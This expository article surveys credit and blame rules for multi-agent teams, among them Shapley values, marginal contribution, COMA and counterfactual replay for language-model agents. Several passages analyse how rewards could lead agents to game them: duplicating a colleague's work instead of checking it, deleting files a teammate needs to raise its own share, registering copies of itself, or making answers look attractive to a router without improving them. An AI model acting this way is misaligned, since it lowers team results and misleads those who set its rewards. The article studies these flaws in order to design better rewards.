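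The best rule wouldn't fix the two-site game. With two agents it is the same as equal share, and even the version for large teams gives an agent 4.18 for sharing A and 4 for covering B alone. A rule that gave each of two agents 30% of a shared site's value would send them to different sites, because an agent would get 3 for sharing A. But that rule's guarantee over all two-agent games of this class is only 59%. Marginal contribution passes the alignment test in every one of these games, yet its worst case is 50%, so alignment and a strong guarantee are different things. Paccagnan and colleagues call it a "non-intuitive fact" that rewards which differ from the team objective can improve the worst case so much.

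The guarantees also understate how well teams do in ordinary cases. Paccagnan and Marden generated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles choose targets and each has an 80% chance of hitting its target. Under equal shares, the worst equilibrium they found gave 74% of the best possible result, compared with a theoretical minimum of 57% for such problems. Under the best rule, the worst equilibrium gave 80%, compared with a minimum of 69%.

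The Shapley value does better when agents make one another more productive. If each extra agent at a site adds more than the one before, no rule of this kind has a stronger guarantee than equal share, but that guarantee can still be poor. For example, if a site's value grows with the square of the number of agents there, the guarantee for ten agents is only 10%.

Results for teams that try to keep a total cost low support the same conclusion as those for coverage. In *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019), Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden studied 20 agents whose shared resources become more expensive as more agents use them. The worst-case ratio of actual to lowest possible cost was up to 1.24 times as high under the Shapley value as under the best rule. They also cite several results suggesting that the Shapley value is the best of the rules whose scores add up. This suggests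 that much of the team's loss comes from requiring the scores to add up.

### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes another form of the same error in moral philosophy. He calls it the Share-of-the-Total View, on which the good a person does is that person's share of what the group achieves.

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You are one of five available rescuers. You could join the other four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. In the Second Rescue Mission, only four rescuers are available, so the hundred will die if you don't join, but you could save fifty others elsewhere.

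| Case | Your choice | Your share | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Rescue Mission | Join the others | 20 | 100 |
| First Rescue Mission | Go elsewhere | 10 | 110 |
| Second Rescue Mission | Join the others | 25 | 100 |
| Second Rescue Mission | Go elsewhere | 50 | 50 |

A person who maximises their own share makes the wrong choice in both cases, letting ten people die needlessly in one and fifty in the other. These shares are also the Shapley values if we calculate them, as in the two-site game, from what each person actually does.

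Parfit considers a repair that adds your effect on other people's shares to your own share. If you join four people who would have succeeded without you, you reduce each of their shares from 25 lives to 20. That total loss of 20 cancels your own share of 20, so you should go elsewhere. If you join three people who would have failed without you, you raise each of their shares from 0 to 25. That total gain of 75, added to your own 25, makes 100, so you should join. The repair works because the shares always sum to the total, so your share plus your effect on everyone else's equals the difference you make to the total, however it is divided.

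Shares can give the better result, however. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay in defence of Parfit's view, considers a mission that saves 100 people and needs four members, each of whom could save 50 alone. If all four have joined, each gets a share of 25 but would get 50 by leaving, so people who follow their shares split up and save 200. People who look only at the total may stay, because one person leaving cuts it from 100 to 50.

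The essay replies that your choice should depend on what the others would really do. If your leaving would lead them to leave too, it saves more lives and the counterfactual test recommends it. If they would stay on the platform regardless, you should stay too. This is the right advice for one person, but it doesn't help a team of agents that choose separately and have already settled on the joint mission. They are stuck in the same way as the two agents who each decline to lift a table alone. Cases like this help explain why a rule that fails the alignment test can have a better worst case than one that passes it.

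In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) defends the Shapley value against Parfit in another way, by valuing each smaller group at what it could have done, whatever its members actually did. In the First Rescue Mission, any group of fewer than four that includes you is then worth 10, because you could have saved the ten people, and any group of exactly four is worth 100. Your Shapley value is 28 if you go elsewhere and 26 if you join the miners' rescuers. In the Second Rescue Mission, it is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you don't, so your Shapley value is now higher for the right choice in both missions.

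The same method repairs the two-site game. Either agent could have produced 10 alone by going to A, so each gets 5 if both are at A and 7 if they split. This works because an agent's actual choice now affects only the full team's result. All the other terms in the formula are fixed, so the agent's score is $J/n$ plus a constant.

Such a score is factored, but it is as hard to learn from as the whole team result, because multiplying a reward by $1/n$ shrinks the signal and the noise equally. Computing it also requires knowing the best result that every possible group could have achieved. The scores no longer reflect who did what, since both agents get 7 whichever of them covers the better site.

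### Desert and choice

A more common defence is that shares are meant to measure how much credit each person deserves for a result, which is a separate question from what anyone should do next. On this view, Parfit's cases show only that we shouldn't use the answer to one question to settle the other.

The essay in defence of Parfit criticises the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria when his mother also chose to use the bed net. In a comment below *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a reader replies that Wenar was dividing credit, whereas Parfit's test is a rule for making decisions. Sempere similarly lists five uses of a score (coordinating, awarding, punishing, incentivising and attributing) and warns that Shapley values are imperfect for the social uses.

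The Shapley value has strengths as an account of desert. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Removing one shooter would not prevent the death, so marginal contribution assigns neither any responsibility for it, while the Shapley value assigns each half. Parfit keeps the counterfactual test for single acts, so he has to add the principle that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

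The defence holds when nobody acts on the verdict. Once a score trains an agent or decides its pay, the judgement of what the agent deserves influences what it does, whether or not anyone intended it to. *The Attribution Moloch*, an essay about competition between charities, describes how this can happen when donors fund the organisations with the largest share of credit. Two charities each provide half the mosquito nets for a region. One works to find a nearer supplier and negotiate a discount, and pays half as much as the other for its nets. If donors divide the credit by money spent, the more careful charity gets only a third of it.

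Dividing credit by spending is much cruder than the Shapley value, but the essay's claim covers all practical formulas. It argues that none of them always gives an agent more credit for choices that do more good overall, so donors should stop dividing up impact. This is too pessimistic about formulas in general, because every factored reward does give an agent more credit for such choices. It is more plausible for charities, since a donor can rarely find out what would have happened if a charity had acted differently.

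### Who counts as an agent

The Shapley value divides the team's result among a list of agents, and the agents' owners may be able to change that list. Suppose both agents in the two-site game are at A, each with 5, and agent 1's owner adds an identical copy that also goes to A. The team's result is still 10, but there are now three interchangeable agents, so by symmetry and full allocation each gets 3.33. The owner of two agents gets 6.67, and agent 2's owner falls from 5 to 3.33 without doing anything differently. An owner with $k$ identical agents gets $10k/(k+1)$, so nine agents would bring in 9 of the 10.

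In false-name manipulation, a term from game theory, one participant enters under several identities to gain an advantage. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example with two sellers whose data are equally useful for training a model. Each earns half of the payment, but a seller who also sells a copy of their data earns two thirds. The paper concludes that Shapley fairness is inadequate for goods that people can copy freely, and adds robustness to replication as a requirement. Software agents are about as easy to copy as data. If a system pays companies by the Shapley values of their agents, as Eslami suggests it might, a company could earn more by registering the same agent twice.

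Some rules remove this incentive, including the Banzhaf value, as *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows. The Banzhaf value also averages an agent's marginal contributions, but it gives every possible group of other agents the same weight. With two agents at A, each gets 5 as before. With three, each agent adds value only when it joins the empty group, which is one of four possible groups, so each gets 2.5 and the owner of two still gets 5 in total. A third copy would lower the owner's total to 3.75.

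The paper also constructs a "Robust Shapley value" by reducing the weights in the Shapley formula. It keeps symmetry, linearity and the zero score for agents that add nothing, but it lacks full allocation, so the scores may sum to less than the team's result. The Banzhaf value also lacks full allocation, and allocates only 7.5 of the 10 once there are three agents. A rule that is robust to copying can still be misaligned. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical for two agents, so both agents in the two-site game would still go to A under the Banzhaf value.

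An owner can also gain credit without duplicating any work. Sempere imagines 30 puppies in a pond, with one organisation that pulls them out and another that dries them. Both are needed to save any of the puppies, so the Shapley value credits each organisation with 15. If the drying organisation splits off a separate group to supply towels, all three groups are necessary and each gets 10. The two parts of the old drying organisation then have 20 between them, up from 15.

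Under the Shapley value, agents may gain by splitting or by merging, depending on the task, even though neither changes the work the team does. Sempere concludes that Shapley values encourage agents to split up as much as possible, but on some tasks they gain by merging. If any two of three agents can finish a job worth 9, each gets 3. If two of them merge into one agent that can finish it alone, the third adds nothing and the merged agent gets all 9, rather than the 6 the two would get separately.

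The list of agents also affects whom an agent chooses to work with. Suppose an orchestrator needs one helper, and neither can produce anything alone. The orchestrator can produce a result worth 10 with another agent or 6 with a software tool. If the list includes agents but not tools, the orchestrator is credited with 5 for using the agent, half of the result, and with all 6 for using the tool. It gets more credit by choosing the tool, but the team produces 4 less.

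### Does Shapley credit prevent competition?

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, reward language-model agents with their Shapley values only when the team succeeds. They count tools as agents, which removes the orchestrator's reason to prefer the tool. After a run with a score between 0 and 1, they estimate what each smaller group would have scored by replaying the run up to the first turn of a missing agent. The remaining agents then continue, while the missing ones do nothing or follow a fixed baseline.

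They say that this credit prevents competition and free-riding. Copying another agent's work should earn almost nothing, and sabotage should not benefit the saboteur because it shrinks the total to be divided. The paper is purely theoretical, but small examples are enough to test these claims.

The Shapley value can give an agent credit for duplicating another agent's work. Suppose two agents can each solve the task alone for a score of 1, and both do so. The second solution adds nothing to the score, but symmetry and full allocation require that each agent get 0.5. An agent's marginal contribution is 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and the Shapley value averages the two orders.

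Copying can even earn an agent more credit than useful work. Suppose agent 2 produces an answer worth 0.8. Agent 1 can write the same answer again, or check agent 2's answer and raise the score to 1.

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both together | Agent 1's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the same answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Check agent 2's answer | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

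Half of agent 1's score depends on what it would achieve alone, and a checker alone achieves nothing because it has nothing to check. An agent trained on this reward would therefore tend to switch from checking to duplicating, and the team's score would fall from 1 to 0.8.

The claim about sabotage is partly right. Suppose each agent alone would score 0.8 and together they score 1, so each gets a share of 0.5. Agent 1 then ruins agent 2's work during the run, and the team's score falls to 0.8. When Yang and colleagues replay the run without agent 1, nobody interferes with agent 2, which scores 0.8 again. The sabotage therefore lowers agent 1's own share from 0.5 to 0.4.

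The damage may instead survive agent 1's removal, for example because agent 1 deleted files in an earlier run that agent 2 still needs. Agent 2 then scores 0 alone, and agent 1 gets the remaining 0.8. The total has shrunk, as Yang and colleagues say it would, but agent 1's share of it has risen from half to all. Their method therefore discourages sabotage only when a replay can undo the damage.

Whether the Shapley value prevents free-riding depends on what one means by free-riding. An agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing, so agents get no credit for merely being present. But the rule ignores how the agents divide the effort. Sempere describes a man who hears of a charitable project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and calls a friend who provides all the money and work. If the project needed both the call and the friend, each gets half the credit. The man would have got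 the same half if he had paid $500 and worked for 50 hours.

Yang and colleagues add a second stage that divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge, which may be another language model, labels each message by whether it advances the agent's overall contribution. Messages with above-average labels then get more of the credit and the others get less. If an agent has a credit of 0.5 and the judge rates two of its four messages helpful and two neutral, a moderate setting gives 0.15 to each helpful message and 0.10 to each neutral one.

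This can teach a useful agent to send fewer pointless messages, but it doesn't correct the incentive to copy, because the messages' rewards always sum to the agent's Shapley value. If an agent's whole output duplicates a colleague's and the judge labels all four of its messages neutral, each message gets 0.125 and the agent still receives the full 0.5.

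## Marginal contribution: a rule that follows the team's goal but does not add up

The Shapley value can reward the wrong choice because much of an agent's score depends on smaller teams that never did the work. Marginal contribution looks only at the team that did. An agent's credit is the team's result minus the result the others would have reached without it:

$$m_i = J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - J(\varnothing, \pi_{-i})$$

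Here $\varnothing$ means that agent $i$ takes no part. This comparison, in which the agent joins last, is one of those that the Shapley value averages.

For blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the team's result with what it would have been if the agent had used its best available policy while the others carried on as before:

$$\beta_i = \max_{\pi_i'} J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

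The maximum depends only on what the other agents do, so an agent's blame is a number it cannot influence minus $J$. That makes blame a difference utility with the sign reversed, so the rule is factored and passes the alignment test.

The credit is the wonderful life utility with absence as the default action. In the two-site game with agent 2 at A, agent 1's credit is 0 for joining agent 2 and 4 for going to B. Its blame is 4 at A and 0 at B, so choosing B over A is worth 4 to agent 1 whether it is scored by credit or by blame.

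Triantafyllou and colleagues checked this property in a simulated grid where two agents control one moving figure. Agent 1 steers and sometimes makes mistakes, and agent 2 can override it, but each override incurs a penalty. Agent 2 plans its overrides using its belief about how reliable agent 1 is, so the team does best when that belief is correct. Marginal contribution gave agent 2 the least blame when its belief was correct, while the Shapley value gave it less blame for a wrong belief than for the correct one. This is because half of agent 2's Shapley blame depends on how well its policy would work if agent 1 acted optimally and never needed overriding.

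### Totals that are too large or too small

Suppose a task is worth 10 and needs both agents. Removing either one reduces the result to 0, so each agent gets a credit of 10 and the credits total 20. If either agent could do the task alone, removing one changes nothing, so each gets 0, although together they produced 10.

A firm with 10 to pay out can't use either set of figures directly. Halving every score would keep the rule aligned and fix the first case, but the two interchangeable agents would still get nothing. The zeros are also easy to misread. Each correctly shows that the team could spare that one agent, but a manager who dismissed both would lose the whole 10.

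Blame has the same problem. When both agents in the two-site game are at A, either could have raised the total by 4, so each is blamed for 4 and the blame adds up to 8 for a loss of 4. When both are at B, the blame adds up to 20 for a loss of 10.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that one number per agent can add up to the result of every possible group, not just the full team, only if the agents never affect the value of one another's work. Since a single agent counts as a group, each agent's number must equal what it produces alone. The result of any larger group must then be the sum of its members' solo results. The Shapley value avoids this limit because its scores have to add up only for the full team.

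Ben-Gal and Tong instead let an agent's contribution depend on which agents are already in the team. If two agents are interchangeable, the first to join contributes 10 and the second contributes 0. If the task needs both, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 10. The contributions sum to the team's total of 10 in any order, but each agent no longer has a single score on which to base its reward.

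### When only a joint change would help

The total can also be zero after a serious failure. When the two agents who could lift a table together both leave it on the floor, the team gets 1 instead of 10. Neither agent could have improved the result alone, so marginal contribution assigns no blame to either.

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how the total blame under each of the main rules changes as a task requires more coordination. Four agents move through a small graph with an upper and a lower level, and each chooses a level at every step. The team earns 1 at each step if at least $m$ agents choose the lower level, and loses 1 otherwise. They varied $m$ from 1 to 4. All four agents always choose the upper level, so the team fails at every step.

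Two of the rules are less familiar. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have gained by changing its own conduct. Average participation, which the paper proposes, splits the gain available to each possible group equally among the members who can make a difference. The exact totals follow from the definitions, because any group of at least $m$ agents could have recovered the whole loss and any smaller group none of it.

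| Total blame as a multiple of the inefficiency | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one agent is enough for the task, each of the four could have prevented the whole loss alone, so each gets the full blame and the total is four times the loss. When the task needs two, no agent could have prevented the loss alone, so the total blame is zero, even though the agents behave exactly as before. A developer who used these scores to choose which agent to improve would find all four at fault in the first case and none in the second.

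Agents that are still learning may escape such a position by chance, because they don't always repeat the same choice. Suppose each agent picks the lower level 5% of the time. If the task needs two agents, there is about a 14% chance that exactly one of the other three picks it at any step, and an agent that joins it then sees the benefit. If the task needs all four, the other three pick it together only once in 8,000 steps on average. The reward is aligned in both cases, but in the second an agent almost never earns more by changing its choice.

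### A worse worst case than the Shapley value

Marginal contribution considers one agent's change at a time, so it can keep a team in a bad arrangement that a misaligned rule would disrupt. Suppose two vans each have a short and a long route. Van 1's short route uses road A, and its long route uses road B plus a detour that costs 1.5. Van 2's short route uses B, and its long route uses A plus a different detour that also costs 1.5. One van on a road costs 1, and two vans on the same road cost 4 because they delay each other.

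The best plan is for both vans to take their short routes, at a total cost of 2. If both take their long routes, the total is 5. From this second plan, van 1 considers switching to its short route.

| Van 1's route, with van 2 on its long route | Total cost | Van 1's charge under marginal contribution | Van 1's charge under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short | 5.5 | 3 | 2 |

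If van 1 switched, the total would rise by 0.5 because both vans would be on A. Marginal contribution correctly attributes that increase to van 1, so van 1 stays where it is. Van 2 also stays, and the team's total remains at 5.

The Shapley value splits the cost of a shared road equally, so van 1 gains by switching even though the total rises. Once van 1 is on A, van 2 pays 3.5 there but could pay 1 on its own short route, so it switches too and the total falls to 2. With other detour costs, marginal contribution can leave the vans stuck at up to three times the lowest total cost, compared with up to twice under the Shapley value.

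Chandan and colleagues found the same order in their worst-case calculations for 20 agents, where the cost of a resource is a power of the number of agents using it.

| Cost of a resource with $j$ users | Worst case under the Shapley value | Worst case under marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $j^{1.2}$ | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| $j^{1.5}$ | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| $j^{2}$ | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Each figure is a multiple of the worst-case cost under the best rule. At $j^2$, the worst-case cost is about 20% higher under marginal contribution than under the Shapley value.

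*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) notes that the best possible plan is always an equilibrium under marginal contribution. From that plan, no agent can raise the team's result by changing its own action, so none can raise its own score. The Shapley value lacks this guarantee. In the two-site game, for example, an agent at B would leave the best plan to share A. Chandan and colleagues cite several studies suggesting a general trade-off, in which rules designed to make the worst case as good as possible tend to make the good equilibria worse.

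Giving every agent the whole team result as its reward would not free the vans either. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) points out that subtracting the result the team would get without the agent does not change that agent's best choice, whatever the others are doing. Agents that take turns making their best choice therefore make the same sequence of choices under both rewards, and can get stuck at the same points.

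### COMA and the agent's usual behaviour

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues brought this kind of credit into the training of neural networks with COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. COMA trains a critic to estimate the team's future reward $Q(s, u)$ when the agents take joint action $u$ in situation $s$. The credit for agent $i$'s action $u_i$ is

$$A_i = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i' \mid s)\, Q(s, (u_i', u_{-i}))$$

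The sum is the aristocrat utility's baseline, the agent's own usual behaviour, with the critic supplying the estimates. (In practice, each agent's policy may see only part of the situation.)

Suppose agent 2 is at A and agent 1 currently goes to A 80% of the time. The baseline is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 14 = 10.8$. Agent 1 gets a credit of −0.8 for going to A and 3.2 for going to B, so training makes B more likely. As agent 1 goes to B more often, the baseline rises towards 14 and the credit for B shrinks towards 0.

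COMA needs a list of possible actions and a critic that values each one accurately. Both are hard to get when an action is a whole message from a language model. The model could have written too many different messages to list, so recent methods rerun the team without the message or with a different one.

### Removing a language-model agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO, a method for training a team of two agents. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, the team produces several joint answers, and the Solver also produces several solo answers without seeing the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker's credit is the reward for a joint answer minus the reward for a solo answer.

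A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the Thinker's reward is the joint answer's score minus the solo answer's score. The Thinker therefore gets 1 if only the joint answer is right, −1 if only the solo answer is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The method then rescales these figures and compares them within each problem. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training, because the solo answer can't depend on what the Thinker has just written. The subtraction reduces noise only if the solo reward is a better baseline than zero.

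Removing the Solver in the same way would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver instead gets a weighted mix of the joint and solo rewards, with more weight on the joint reward if the Thinker has been helpful. This mix is not a marginal contribution. The solo reward is not part of the team objective, so the proof for the Thinker doesn't carry over to the Solver.

Li and colleagues trained four small open models this way and compared them with teams in which both agents received the joint reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems.

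| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

All four models improved on MATH500, but only by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. AMC23 has 40 problems, so its large swings in both directions may be mostly chance. On a third set, taken from Chinese university entrance exams, two models improved and two got worse. Another model, OLMo 3 7B, trained with a different algorithm, fell from 87.0% to 84.4% on MATH500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers.

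Better credit for the Thinker may not have been able to raise accuracy much, because the Solver seems to rarely need the Thinker. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three of the trained teams, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

### Replaying the work with another message

Deleting an agent changes what later agents read, and Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters. On 150 problems with a team of three, they deleted the first agent's message and let the others finish. Deletion changed the average reward by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, sometimes up and sometimes down, compared with the messages the agent normally sends. Part of that change is chance, because each average came from a small number of runs.

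This shift is harmless when the scores are used only to train that agent, because it adds the same amount to the credit of every message the agent might have sent. It matters when somebody compares credit across agents, because each agent's score shifts by a different amount.

Their own method reruns the team from the same point with different messages, so it compares messages sent in the same situation. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other candidates. If a plan leads to a right answer in three of four reruns and the other plans succeed half the time, the plan earns $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$. The baseline leaves out the message's own result, so a good message doesn't raise the average it is compared with.

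Chen and colleagues call this credit exact because it uses no fitted model and its only error is sampling noise. But that noise can be large. To measure it, they split the reruns of the first agent's messages into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages alike. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a team of two, 0.16 in a chain of three, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The correlation fell mainly because the opening message of a long chain made very little difference to the final answer. As the team grew from two agents to ten, the variance in the messages' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003, while the noise variance only doubled. With four reruns per message, the ranking in the longest chain was no better than chance.

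Replay can take less computation than one might expect, because each rerun repeats only the later part of the work. In a team of two, the method generated 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for methods that start every run afresh. With a higher limit on message length, it used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a standard method with a learned critic. The gains in that setting were modest. The average score over four sets of problems rose from 63.0% before training to 64.2% with MAPPO and 65.3% with replay.

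### What each baseline rewards

An example from Ben-Gal and Tong shows how much the baseline matters. Two agents each answer a question, and a router chooses which answer to use, picking agent 1's 80% of the time. A right answer is worth 1. If agent 1 were absent, the router would always use agent 2's answer. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and could have given a right answer here.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Credit against agent 1's absence | Credit against its usual answer | Credit against its best answer |
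|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.8 | −0.48 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.48 | −0.8 |

Agent 1 scores 0.8 more for a right answer than for a wrong one under all three baselines, so its incentive to be right is the same. But the level of its score differs between baselines, which matters when someone uses the score for pay, selection or blame.

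If an agent is judged by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without that agent, it gets no credit for a right answer that a colleague also had, and no blame for a wrong answer if the colleague was also wrong. This works for deciding whether to keep the agent, but as a reward it would depend heavily on how good the agent's colleagues are.

Comparing an agent's answer with its usual answer works well for training but makes no sense as a way to set wages. The differences average to zero, so the agent's long-run pay would be zero however good it was.

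Comparison with the best answer gives no positive credit, only blame for falling short. It also penalises ability. Suppose both agents in the two-site game are at A. Agent 1's blame is 4 if it could have reached B and 0 if it could not, even though its behaviour and the result are the same. An owner who controls what an agent can do could therefore lower the agent's blame by limiting its abilities.

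A similar-looking rule, which pays only the agent whose answer the router uses, is misaligned. Suppose agent 1's answer is worth 0.5 and agent 2's is worth 1. If agent 1 makes its answer more attractive to the router without improving it, and the router picks it 90% of the time instead of 80%, agent 1's average pay rises from 0.40 to 0.45 while the team's average result falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the error in this rule equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

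For training, they prove that a baseline that ignores the agent's own output can help only by reducing noise. Their experiments with small Llama models on school mathematics problems are consistent with this. With three agents, accuracy rose by 4.6 points under the shared reward and by 3.4 points under an estimate of how much each agent added compared with its absence, but this difference is too small to be meaningful. With nine agents, the contribution estimate did better in 24 of 30 paired comparisons. At one high learning rate, accuracy collapsed in 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward and in none of those trained on the estimate.

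A poor estimate of the marginal contributions can remove this advantage. When the contributions were calculated exactly, the training updates were about 0.37 times as noisy as those from the shared reward. With the researchers' first estimate, they were 1.9 times as noisy early in training and 15.4 times as noisy after it. That estimate divides by the router's chance of picking each agent, and some of those chances became very small once the router came to favour certain agents. In the nine-agent test, the router picked agents at random, so the chances did not shrink.

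All of this assumes that the agent can't influence its baseline. In the sabotage example for the Shapley value, agent 1 deletes files that agent 2 needs. This raises agent 1's marginal contribution from 0.2 to 0.8, an increase twice as large as the one in its Shapley share. Replaying only agent 1's latest message would remove the reward for the damage, because the files would be missing from every rerun. The replay would penalise the damage only if it started before agent 1 deleted the files.

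## Why no blame rule has every desirable property

In the two-site game, Shapley credit leads both agents to the better site, but Shapley blame does not. When both agents are at A, the team is 4 short of its best result and each agent gets a blame of 2. If either agent moves to B, the shortfall disappears and neither gets any blame. A change that removes the whole shortfall can never raise anyone's Shapley blame, because it leaves no blame to divide, but a change that removes only part of the shortfall can.

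Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that other blame rules can't avoid this fault without giving something else up. To state their result, let $\Delta_S$ be the most that a group $S$ could have added to the team's result if its members had changed their policies together and everyone else had carried on as before. For the full team, this is the inefficiency $\Delta$. No blame rule has all four of these properties on every task:

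- the blame sums exactly to $\Delta$ (full allocation);
- two agents that would add the same amount to the gain of every group get the same blame (symmetry);
- an agent that would add nothing to the gain of any group gets no blame (invariance);
- an agent never gets more blame for a change that leaves the team's performance equal or better (performance monotonicity).

### A patch that blocks the repair

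The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2, once and simultaneously. The table gives the team's result.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

The paper gives only the numbers, but the actions could represent choices about a broken machine, where 0 means leaving it alone, 1 means applying a quick patch that makes a full repair impossible, and 2 means repairing it.

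At first both agents play 0. Then agent 1 applies the patch, and the team's result rises from 0 to 0.9.

| | $\Delta_{\{1\}}$ | $\Delta_{\{2\}}$ | $\Delta_{\{1,2\}}$ | Agent 1's blame | Agent 2's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 plays 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The first three properties determine the blame in both rows. When both agents play 0, either could have repaired the machine alone, so symmetry gives them equal blame. Full allocation makes the total 2, so each gets 1. After the patch, agent 2 cannot improve the result, either alone or together with agent 1. Invariance therefore sets its blame to 0, and full allocation leaves the remaining 1.1 to agent 1. Agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the team's result by 0.9, which performance monotonicity forbids. This contradiction doesn't depend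 on how the rule calculates blame, so no rule can have all these properties.

The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it must produce these figures, and its formula shows where the extra blame comes from. For two agents,

$$\beta_1 = \tfrac12\,\Delta_{\{1\}} + \tfrac12\left(\Delta_{\{1,2\}} - \Delta_{\{2\}}\right)$$

The patch lowers both $\Delta_{\{1\}}$ and $\Delta_{\{1,2\}}$ by 0.9, which reduces agent 1's blame by 0.9. But it also lowers $\Delta_{\{2\}}$ from 2 to 0, which adds 1 to agent 1's blame. Before the patch, agent 2 shared the blame because it could have repaired the machine. Agent 1's patch removed that option, so agent 1 now carries all the blame.

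This is quite a reasonable judgment of who could still have done better, but it gives agent 1 an incentive to leave the machine broken if the only alternative it considers is the patch. An agent that also tries the full repair will find that it brings no blame, so the danger is greatest when agents or their developers improve in small steps. A developer who partly fixes an agent, sees its blame rise and undoes the fix has made the team worse.

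### Favouring one agent does not help

Dropping symmetry would not make the incentives right, though it looks like the easiest property to give up. A firm might be willing to blame the senior agent first, for example. The following argument drops symmetry altogether. It uses the game from the paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, but the argument is not in that paper.

Suppose both agents play 0 and the rule divides the blame of 2 between them in any way at all. If agent 1 alone applies the patch, invariance and full allocation give it a blame of 1.1. By performance monotonicity, its original blame can't have been lower than that. The game is the same from agent 2's side, so if agent 2 alone had applied the patch, it too would have got 1.1, and its original blame must also have been at least 1.1. Hence

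$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 \ge 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2$$

but full allocation allows only 2. If the senior agent takes all 2 at the start, the junior agent begins with 0, and its blame jumps to 1.1 when it applies the patch. Negative scores would not help either, since nothing in the argument requires blame to be positive.

The conflict is therefore between full allocation, invariance and performance monotonicity. A rule can have any two of them, and the Shapley value, marginal contribution and an equal split of the blame each have a different pair.

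### How bad the patch has to be

The patch could be worth any $r$ with $0 < r < 2$, not only 0.9, and we can compare agent 1's blame before and after it applies the patch. The last rule in the table is average participation, the new rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose.

| Rule | Before | After | After, $r = 0.9$ | After, $r = 0.4$ | Blame rises if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | $2 - r$ | 1.10 | 1.60 | $r < 1$ |
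| Marginal contribution | 2 | $2 - r$ | 1.10 | 1.60 | never |
| Equal split | 1 | $(2 - r)/2$ | 0.55 | 0.80 | never |
| Average participation | 1 | $\tfrac23(2 - r)$ | 0.73 | 1.07 | $r < 0.5$ |

Under the Shapley value, agent 1's blame rises if the patch achieves less than half of what a repair would. Under average participation, the threshold is a quarter.

Marginal contribution does not satisfy full allocation. When both agents play 0, each gets a blame of 2, so the scores add up to twice the loss. After the patch, the scores happen to add up to the loss, which is why agent 1's blame is then the same as under the Shapley value. For agent 1, the two rules differ only in the blame they assign before the patch.

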